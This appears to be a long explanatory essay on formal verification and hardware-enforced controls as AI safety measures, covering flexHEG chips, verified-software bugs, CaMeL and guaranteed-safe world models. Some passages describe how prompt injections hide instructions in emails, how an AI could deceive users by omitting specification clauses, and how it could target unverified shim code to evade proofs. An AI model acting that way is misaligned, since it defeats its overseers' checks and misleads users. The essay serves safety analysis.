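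*Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, which Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, reports the case closest to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. According to Help Net Security, Claude found a flaw in Caliptra's firmware update process that could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. Engineers patched it before Anthropic published the study. The flaw undermined secure boot, on which every later step depends, so unapproved firmware might skip the proof check and let any AI program run.

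This is a strong reason not to rely on current hardware, but also an argument for formal verification. "Run only firmware with a valid signature" is a short, clear rule, and a proof of it for the whole update process would have ruled the bug out. Such a proof would be a large undertaking. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells a tool for analysing chip designs, counted more than 300,000 lines of circuit description in Caliptra. That is about 34 times the length of seL4's C code, although the two kinds of line are not equivalent. Engineers would also have to update the proof as the design changes. NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023), an outside review commissioned by Microsoft, covered version 0.9, and the design has changed since.

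Fixing a design does not fix the machines already in use. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. The flawed version of any firmware also keeps its valid signature, so the chip's owner can reinstall it unless the chip rejects versions older than the newest one it has run.

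### From a proven design to a manufactured chip

Even a complete proof would cover only Caliptra's design, a text that describes circuits. Software turns this text into a layout of transistors, and a factory, often in another country, makes the chip. Somebody at the factory could add a component without changing the text. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. Each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, the capacitor charges a little, until it opens a back door. The proof of the design would still be valid, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to run that instruction often enough to reveal the change.

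Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips and compare them with the layout. If a fraction f of a large batch contains the extra part, the chance that n inspected chips all look normal is

(1 − f)^n

If the factory had altered 1% of the chips and inspectors sampled 300, they would miss the tampering only 5% of the time. But if it had altered just 10 chips out of 100,000, they would miss it 97% of the time. Sampling is therefore likely to catch changes to a whole production line but unlikely to catch a few chips altered for one buyer. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure factories, a record of each chip's movements after manufacture, and "design for transparency", meaning chips designed so that the available sensors are guaranteed to detect tampering above a certain level. Nobody has yet shown that such a design is possible for an advanced AI chip.

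### A second processor to supervise the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most developed proposal for AI chips that enforce rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a guarantee processor, which outsiders can audit, to monitor how an AI chip is used, and a secure enclosure to protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The whole system would be open source, and its rules could change over time. It could limit the computing power used in a training run, allow a model to run only under agreed conditions, or let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights.

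The guarantee processor could enforce a training limit without analyzing the neural network, by counting the chip's operations and halting the chip at an agreed total. This makes flexHEG more practical than a chip that requires a safety proof for each AI program, but the guarantee is also weaker, because a dangerous model may stay within the limit. If useful safety proofs for AI became available, the guarantee processor could in principle run the proof checker as well.

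The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* argued that governments can impose safety rules only if they can assure one another that no credible effort could get around those rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see the greatest advantage of such hardware in international agreements. A chip could give checkable assurances about its past and future behaviour, such as that it took no part in a forbidden training run or that it will reject unlicensed programs, so rival countries could rely on the chips instead of each other's word.

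Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, cites HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. This is good evidence that the guarantee processor's code can be made secure, but the 2025 attacks were physical, so the scheme depends just as much on the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II*, set out technical options for building the system, which was still a proposal when they wrote.

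### How far the law has got

The US Congress is considering a more modest requirement, which concerns a chip's location rather than the software it runs. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers still moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

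Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventory. A House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last senior lawmaker whose consent the bill needed had agreed to include it in the final package, which Congress still had to pass.

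The act may not require new hardware. The House committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would accept periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism and give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a smuggler could move chips before an audit unless audits were random or at very short notice.

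Chipmakers have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it. Nvidia never put this in writing. According to Eastland, it has since announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This suggests that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate, but it doesn't show that software on the owner's machine could resist an owner who wanted to deceive it.

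Security experts also disagree about the side effects of tracking chips' locations. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the tracking mechanism. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that location checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance, and would let the United States export more chips because fewer would be diverted.

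### Would everyone adopt it?

Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme needs a worldwide standard, but buyers who dislike it may go elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised this as an advantage. He expects chip controls to have the same effect and to benefit Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. If tracking alone could drive customers away, a chip that also restricted which programs they could run would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

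Tegmark and Omohundro reply to worries about expense by asking how much human survival is worth, and mention sums of up to $50 trillion. But a government that accepts the expense may still refuse to join because it expects a rival to cheat. The flexHEG proposal addresses this fear better, provided that each side can inspect the other's chips and trust the factories that make them.

Another gap is that existing chips would still run software that lacks a proof. *Can hardware save us from software* notes that owners would have to replace or retrofit these chips, which gets harder as manufacturers produce more of them. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip complied with the standard, the old chips would provide at most an eighth of the total after three years. But they would be as powerful as before, and developers keep finding ways to run more capable AI on the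 same hardware.

Provable contracts on DNA synthesisers and other dangerous machines would limit what someone could do with an old chip, but they would do little against harms that need no special machine, such as fraud or propaganda.

### Who holds the switch?

Whoever issues the tokens could shut down a competitor, a newspaper's computers or another country's hospitals. A thief who stole the issuing key could keep a banned system running. Tegmark and Omohundro propose restraining the issuer with a meta-contract, such as a voting rule.

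One could divide the power among n issuers and let chips run only with signatures from at least k of them. Any k issuers could then keep an AI running, and any n − k + 1 could stop it by withholding their signatures. Raising k therefore makes wrongful approval harder but wrongful shutdown easier. With five issuers and k = 3, it takes three to approve a system and three to shut it down. With k = 5, all five must approve a system, but any one of them can switch off every chip.

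Dalrymple's requirements for flexHEG address a different abuse: the hardware must not undermine the owner's trust or open a covert channel for surveillance. An open design would let owners check this. Proof-carrying code reduces the issuer's power further, because a chip that checks proofs itself can run programs without anyone's hourly permission. Anyone who can write a compliant program can run it, including a critic of the government. But somebody must still be able to correct a bad specification, and whoever can do so decides what every chip will accept. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that no technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

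## Can safety requirements be written precisely enough to prove?

People can write some safety requirements precisely enough, but it is easy to leave something out, and a proof checker will not notice. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. The AI could deliver this program with a valid proof. The specification omits the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input.

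That clause can also be written incorrectly. If it requires only that the same values appear in both lists, a program can satisfy it by turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, which loses an item. The correct version requires every value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. For a list of numbers, the two clauses then allow only one output. For customer records sorted by surname, they may allow several, since they don't fix the order of two customers called Smith. Whether that order matters depends on what the next program does with the list.

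### Where bugs survived in verified systems

Sorting is familiar enough that most programmers would spot the gap. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such gaps in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which must agree even when messages go missing or a server fails. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that keep the servers in agreement. Those protocols are the hardest part to program and the part the developers had verified.

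Eleven of the bugs involved the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's server treated each read from the network as a client's whole request, and crashed when it received only part of one. It also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not mark the ones that were part of the data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. In each case, the proof relied on an assumption that the surrounding code violated.

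One of these 11 bugs caused a crash in code generated from the verified program. A function ran out of memory when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory it used.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's report, which could show no errors even if the prover had crashed. The tool would then pass any program, including one that asserted something false. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

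The last two were in specifications. In one of Chapar's example clients, a check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. If the network duplicates an instruction to pay $100, for instance, the server should pay only once. IronFleet did handle duplicates correctly, but when the researchers changed seven lines to switch this off, the altered program still passed verification. The developers had known about the omission and replied that "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove, does not include this requirement. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect the term to include it.

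Compiler testing has produced a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, found by compiling random C programs with several compilers and comparing the results. In CompCert, the verified compiler, six bugs that produced wrong code were in the front end, which had not been proved correct at the time. Two more came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the size limit of a 16-bit field, so CompCert put −44,432 into a field that holds nothing below −32,768. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction. Every other compiler had bugs in its optimisation stages, but six years of processor time spent on testing revealed none in CompCert's.

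According to a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, later tests found that CompCert sometimes stopped with an internal error. These errors are consistent with CompCert's theorem, which covers only the code that the compiler produces. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, just as the empty list satisfies the careless specification for sorting.

A test from April 2026 shows that AI-written proofs leave the same kinds of gap. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proven in Lean that decompression reverses compression for any input under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked the program without knowing that anyone had verified it. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found that a 156-byte file could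 crash the program if its header listed several exabytes of data. The proofs did not cover the code that reads archive headers.

The agent also found a flaw in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could write far beyond the space it had reserved. This kind of wrap-around, which can also make a proof about array access false on a real processor, occurred in the trusted base of a leading proof assistant.

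These studies are good evidence that verification works for the properties it covers. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can break its stated requirement only if the code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. They also counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports from one year of work on four unverified systems, but warn that the counts are not comparable because those systems are much larger. The results are less reassuring for controlling an AI, because an AI trying to get around a proof could concentrate on the few hundred lines that connect verified code to the rest of the system.

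### Can anyone check a definition?

AI now produces verified software far faster than experts can review it, which makes the choice of definitions more important. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that the definitions, the model of the system and the prover need outside review, but the proof does not because a machine has checked it. He contrasts this with testing, where anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the input that causes it. A proof is meant to show that no input causes a failure, and one mistaken definition can undermine the whole result.

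People used to trust the phrase "formally verified" partly because verification took so much work. Nobody would spend years proving something trivial about a compiler and then stake a career on it, and other experts examined the result and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of verified software perhaps a thousandfold, which removes this safeguard. He wants people to stop calling software "verified" and instead name the properties they proved and list what they had to trust.

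Software can do some of the checking. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random parts of a program and reruns the verifier. If the proof still passes, the specification did not require the disabled part. In a sorting program with the careless specification, for example, the tool might disable the line that adds items to the output, and the program would still pass despite returning an empty list. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing rule about duplicate requests. In a similar small test, DeepMind put two old bugs back into Signal's code.

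Another method is to prove consequences of the specification and check whether they are acceptable. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with one for a simple counter, and proved that a single request to add to the counter could leave it at any value. Few people would accept this behavior, and it is much easier to judge than the specification itself.

Both methods only bring a gap to someone's attention. IronFleet's developers knew about theirs and did not think it was a mistake. So Keles is right that a machine cannot settle whether a definition is the one people wanted, although it can help them notice when it is not. The reason, according to Fedorin (2026) in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, is that whether a program meets its specification is a question within logic, but whether the specification serves its purpose usually depends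 on the world outside the computer. A better proof assistant would answer only the first question.

Even careful teams have to do this comparison by hand. Anthropic's FlashProve, which produces cryptographic proofs of a language model's answers, exists as a research paper, a protocol in Lean and working code. According to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that all three agree, and someone has to read the Lean statements to find out.

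Keles also expects software to be harder to specify the closer it is to its users. A database has a simple mathematical description, whereas a user interface depends on guidelines, customer demands and taste. One can therefore prove particular facts about an interface but not that it is correct overall. By this measure, an AI that talks to people and acts for them is among the hardest software to specify.

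### Can AI work out the missing rules?

Most software has no written specification. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the rules code depends on for safety are usually implicit in how other parts of the program call it. If AI could recover these rules, people would only have to approve them.

In Anthropic's December study of 21 known bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found far more of them by informal proof when it knew the broken rule than when it had to infer it. The bugs came from the database SQLite and three libraries for images and compression. The researchers counted a bug as found if an input from the model gave different results in the faulty and repaired versions. They also tried three other methods, and Help Net Security reports the scores for all four:

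| Method | Bugs found with the rule | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof, in prose | 21 | 8 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution, which solves for inputs that reach a given point | 2 | 0 |
| Fuzzing, with AI help | 1 | 0 |

Without the rule, attempting a proof worked no better than ordinary review. This may be because a proof needs a definite claim, and a model that guesses the wrong claim may prove it and move on. But a difference of three bugs between the methods is too small to establish this.

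The gap between 21 and 8 probably overstates how much a general specification would help. The researchers gave the model the exact rule that the code violated, which also indicated where to look. A full specification of SQLite would contain many rules, and the code satisfies nearly all of them.

The same study shows that AI can infer some rules unaided. Informal proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier and several dozen in the compiler for the language Rust. Both programs have unusually clear purposes, since the eBPF verifier must reject unsafe programs and safe Rust code must never touch freed memory. However, the researchers say that forming a hypothesis from source code alone is a challenge.

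Inferring rules from code is risky because the code may be wrong. Lim and colleagues describe an invented library that compares each read with the stream's total size instead of the bytes left. An AI might infer from this code that a request must not exceed the total size. The code obeys that rule, so the AI could then prove the buggy program correct.

Other sources of evidence reduce this risk. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers properties of Python programs from their documentation as well as their code, then runs tests to find violations. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a tool that writes each inferred rule into the program as a check, for example that two records of an image's colour channels always match. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that make the check fail. If it finds one, either the program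 or the rule is wrong, and the tool examines which. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than the best comparable AI agents. This is a good way to find bugs, but a rule may still be the wrong one even if the fuzzer finds no failures.

Two of the engineers behind the seL4 proof, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, warn that letting AI write specifications can give developers a false sense of security. The risk is greater when the same AI writes the specification, the code and the proof, because a single misunderstanding can then affect all three and every check will still pass. An AI that wanted to deceive its users could leave a clause out of the specification and give a valid proof that the code meets what remains, without exploiting any flaw in the proof checker.

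### From passwords to harm

Some safety requirements leave people much more to decide than others before a proof is possible. The easiest concern events inside a computer, such as crashes and invalid memory accesses, which software can define automatically, whatever the program is for. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of this kind. The requirements below run roughly from easy to hard.

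| Requirement | A formal version | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| No access without credentials | An account opens only for someone who has presented a valid credential | When a credential stops being valid |
| No leaks | Changing a secret never changes what an outsider can observe | Which exceptions to allow |
| Least privilege | A program's permissions include nothing that its task does not need | What the task needs |
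| No deception | No agreed version | What counts as misleading, and how to tell what an AI believes |
| No harm to humans | No agreed version | What harm is, to whom, over what period, and compared with what |

Even the first row needs care. If the formal version requires only that someone entered a valid password at some earlier time, a person who logged in once in January can still get in after the company cancels the password in March. The specification must also require that nobody has logged out or cancelled the password since. It also needs a clause about letting legitimate users in, because a computer that admits nobody satisfies every other clause.

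The rule against leaks is exact but too strict. A login screen that rejects a wrong guess reveals something about the password, so the rule would forbid every login screen. Somebody has to list the exceptions and judge whether an attacker could combine them.

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs. Once someone has written down who may do what, enforcement of those permissions is well suited to proof, as the work on seL4 showed. The list is simple to write for a program that displays one file, but much harder for an AI agent asked to "sort out my trip to Lisbon", because nobody knows at the start which websites, messages and payments this will involve.

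Harm is harder to define precisely. A surgeon injures patients to heal them, and a loan that helps one family can ruin another. Deciding whether an action harmed someone usually requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which no sensor can record. People also disagree about how to weigh a small risk to many against a large one to a few. A formal definition would have to settle these questions before a proof could begin, and the proof would also need a model of how actions affect people.

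Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with the easy requirements, which already make AI harder to steal or misuse, and having people write the harder ones with AI's help. This order is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people will ever manage to write the requirements in the last two rows. An AI that people have authorised to act can also do damage without breaking any rule in the first two rows.

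### Rules for what an agent may do

One way to narrow this gap is to place formal rules on an agent's actions but not its reasoning. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called CaMeL. CaMeL protects agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

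1. One language model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: read the notes, find the address and the document, send the email.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no tools, so hidden instructions in the notes cannot make it do anything else.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
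4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and blocks the action or asks the user if the policy forbids it.

An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the first model never receives the notes. But the attacker could still replace Bob's address with another. A policy that allows a document to be sent only to people who already have permission to read it would stop the email.

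On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and making payments, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an agent without the protection. That reduction is modest for an email assistant, but it might be larger for open-ended work, where the agent has to change its plan in response to what it reads.

Debenedetti and colleagues describe the security as provable, but it follows from the system's design rather than from a machine-checked proof. The interpreter and the policies are part of the trusted base. People also have to write and maintain the policies, which brings back the problem of least privilege. A user who gets too many approval requests may start to accept them without reading. CaMeL does not stop an attacker from making the second model give the user a false summary, because a false summary breaks no rule about where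 data may go.

The policies would offer some protection even if the model that writes the program were hostile, because the interpreter checks every action regardless of its source. A hostile model could not email a secret file to a stranger if the policy forbade it, but it could still delete files that the user is allowed to delete.

### Must every definition of harm be incomplete?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful, and I the AI's specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain O is, in bits, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context, so that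 H(O) > 0,

I(O;I) < H(O)

The specification then always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful. Young's paper summarizes work in progress and gives no full proof, but it attributes the result to the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, and to harm being "external" to the AI.

The standard theorem does not establish a strict inequality. It shows that processing data cannot add information about O, which allows I(O;I) to equal H(O). If O is the toss of a fair coin and I is a perfect record of it, both quantities are one bit. To get a strict inequality, Young has to assume that no specification can match the truth about harm in every case. Since I(O;I) is defined as H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once I is known, this assumption restates the conclusion. It may still be true. Young notes that medicine has not produced a complete definition of harm in thousands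 of years, which is better evidence than the formula.

Safety also doesn't require a complete definition. Suppose one in ten of the actions open to an AI is harmful, and a cautious rule forbids two in ten, including all the harmful ones. The rule is incomplete in Young's sense, since half of what it forbids is harmless, but it allows no harmful actions. A second rule forbids nine-tenths of the harmful actions and nothing else. Young proposes measuring how well an AI is aligned by the ratio I(O;I)/H(O). If every action is equally likely, the cautious rule scores 57% and the second rule 83%, although only the second allows harm.

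Young's remedy fits this better than the theorem does. It would use hardware to limit a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software commands, much as a circuit breaker responds only to the current. These limits are also formal specifications. They replace harm with quantities that engineers can measure, although the robot will sometimes be slower than it needs to be. Provable contracts on drones and DNA synthesisers follow the same approach.

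How useful a cautious rule is depends on how much it forbids. A synthesiser that makes only sequences from an approved list could still serve many laboratories. For an AI that gives advice, nobody has found a measurable quantity that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and the only rule certain to exclude every harmful answer is to forbid all answers.

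## Does a proof about a model hold in the physical world?

A proof about a model holds in the physical world only to the extent that the world behaves as the model describes. Software comes close to meeting this condition because engineers build processors to follow written rules, although a chip can still fail or be tampered with. No one has a complete description of how wet roads, human cells or crowds behave, so to prove something about them, people must first write a model and then test how accurate it is.

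*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and 12 others, makes this description an explicit part of the safety argument. A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes.

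A requirement needs a world model when it concerns what happens in the physical world and not just what the program outputs. An engineer can prove that a program never sends more than 5 volts to a robot arm's motor by examining the program alone. To prove that the arm never hits anyone, she also has to describe the arm's weight, the motor's response and where people might stand.

### What counts as a guarantee

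In the formal definition, a policy π chooses the AI's next action based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. The world model m takes the state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ gives each combination of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a car completes a year without a collision. The verifier calculates or estimates this score, ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Ideally, society would set that range by collective deliberation.

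The model returns a set of distributions because people can't always assign probabilities to what they don't know. For a fair coin, one distribution is enough, with 50% for each side. If somebody has bent the coin and nobody knows how, the model could include every probability of heads from 30% to 70%, and the verifier would have to consider them all.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does. The definition also allows an estimate of that limit that converges to the correct value with more computation. This last form is much weaker, because the estimate may still be badly wrong when the calculation stops.

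Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: None needed, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
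| Safety specification | 0: None | 3: Handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: No quantitative guarantee | 4: An automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: A proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts a verifier as strong only from grade 8, where it can state after a finite time how much it has left unchecked. Grade 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people can trust a short proof checker without reading the proof. A world model reaches grade 4 if someone has proven that it is a valid simplification of the laws of physics.

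One system can combine several grades, such as an exact model of its own sensors and a rough model of the people around it. But a high grade for one component can't make up for a low grade for another. For example, a grade 1 world model is a simulator learned by a neural network that nobody can read, so even a perfect verifier could prove only that the AI is safe inside the simulator.

The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for much of the physical world.

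### A car that stops in the proof

Suppose engineers want to prove that a car can stop before it reaches an obstacle 50 m ahead. The car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and their world model gives it a braking deceleration of 5 m/s². If the brakes act at once, a car with speed v and constant deceleration a stops after a distance

d = v² / (2a)

which is 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. The engineers have their proof, with 10 m to spare.

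On a wet road, the tyres may grip only well enough for the car to brake at 3 m/s². The car then needs 20² / (2 × 3), or about 67 m, to stop. After 50 m it is still moving at √(20² − 2 × 3 × 50) = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, and it hits the obstacle. The proof correctly establishes that a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in time, but this car braked at only 3 m/s². A second proof checker would also have accepted the proof, because the error was in the description of the road.

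The engineers can repair the model by replacing the single value with a range. If the proof has to hold for every deceleration from 3 to 8 m/s², the car may approach at no more than √(2 × 3 × 50), about 17 m/s. To cover ice as well, where the car might decelerate at only 1 m/s², they would have to lower the limit to 10 m/s. The guarantee then holds in worse weather, but the car also has to drive slowly on dry days unless it can detect whether the road is icy.

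*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the same method for modelling people. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so the model specifies a range of possible behaviour, and the verifier has to prove safety for all of it. This range is also hard to choose. If the model allows pedestrians to step off the kerb at any moment, no car can be proved safe when passing them at a useful speed, but if it includes only pedestrians who look first, the proof doesn't cover a child who runs after a ball.

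A car can also check the model's assumptions while it drives. In the paper's driving example, monitors detect when the assumptions no longer hold and hand control to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions and follows fewer safety rules. The car needs this backup because switching off its controller while it is moving would be dangerous. If a monitor recognises a wet road from 200 m away, the car has plenty of time to slow to 17 m/s, but if the monitor detects the problem only when the tyres start to slip, the car needs 67 m to stop and has only 50 m.

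### The larger error decides

A simple bound shows how much model error matters. Harm happens either when the model is wrong or when it is right, so

P(harm) ≤ P(model is wrong) + P(harm if the model is right)

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The chance of harm is then at most 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.010001, or just over 1%. Years of work on a better proof might reduce the second term to one in a billion, but the bound would still be just over 1%. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would cut the bound to about 0.5%.

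The true risk may be far below the bound, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. For example, an error about a car's brakes does no damage on an empty road. But this margin can't be relied on much against an adversary, who would choose conditions where the model is wrong, such as a wet day, and put an obstacle in the car's way.

Small errors also accumulate. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that someone has proven safe for n steps should stay safe with probability at least

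(1 − ε)^n

If an AI makes one decision a second and ε is one in a million, the formula gives a lower bound of about 92% after a day (86,400 steps), but only about 7% after 30 days. The AI may do much better than 7%, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising an AI for a limited period, after which it must shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier and gives engineers regular chances to correct the model. But if they don't correct it, 30 one-day guarantees provide no more assurance than one 30-day guarantee.

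No proof can supply the 1% or the value of ε. They have to come from experience, as testers' figures do. As a simple example of a safety estimate from testing, the paper says that a car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once per million miles. This is somewhat generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one per million would take about three million failure-free miles. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, and the paper notes that other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

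Formal verification can't replace measurement of the world, but engineers can use a world model to decide what to measure. If the model assumes that tyres grip a wet road to a certain degree, they can test that assumption in an afternoon. If they relied on ordinary driving, they wouldn't discover an error in it until a car happened to meet an obstacle at high speed in the rain.

This supports the paper's main defence of world models, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then challenge the figure of 5 m/s², which they couldn't do if the assumption were hidden in a network's training data. This is a good reason to write world models, but the assumptions in them can still be false.

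### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 critique that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He thought people might at best get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

A proof needs rules to reason from. The rules of chess fit on a page, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. For example, a biologist can't look up a rule that determines whether a new molecule will damage the liver.

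A prediction also needs data about the starting state, and nobody can measure every cell in a person's body. Dickson argued that proving by simulation that a molecule is harmless would require simulating entire human bodies, each with an estimated 36 trillion cells, over years. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes part of this, noting in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics. The paper proposes inferring those facts from observations and allowing generously for uncertainty.

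Dickson concluded that the guarantees available in practice would be much weaker than the word "proof" suggests. The braking example is consistent with this, because its arithmetic is exact but the reliability of its result depends on a measurement of tyres.

### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions from them. He first disputed that the rules are incomplete. He argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience and fail only in extreme conditions, such as near black holes.

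This may well be true, but it doesn't provide a usable world model. Nobody can calculate a tyre's grip on a wet road from the laws that govern quarks and electrons, because the calculation is far too large. Engineers measure the grip instead, and their measurements cover only the kinds of tyre and road they tested. Physicists know many of the steps from fundamental laws to the equations engineers use, but each step involves an approximation that works only in some situations.

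His better reply was that engineers don't have to prove things about whatever systems happen to exist. They can design systems so that a proof is possible. Nor does a proof have to predict everything a system will do. Omohundro's example was a weight on a spring, which obeys the law

½mv² + ½kx² = constant

where m is the weight's mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The left side is the total energy. If someone pulls the weight 10 cm to one side and lets go, it can never move more than 10 cm from the resting point, because that would take more energy than it has. This is true for a second or a century, and nobody has to simulate the motion. Friction only removes energy, so the limit also holds for a real spring as long as nothing pushes the weight.

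This is a good answer to the claim that guarantees can cover only short periods, but it works only for systems that have such a quantity and that engineers can shield from outside interference. Nobody knows of an equivalent for an immune system, an economy or a conversation.

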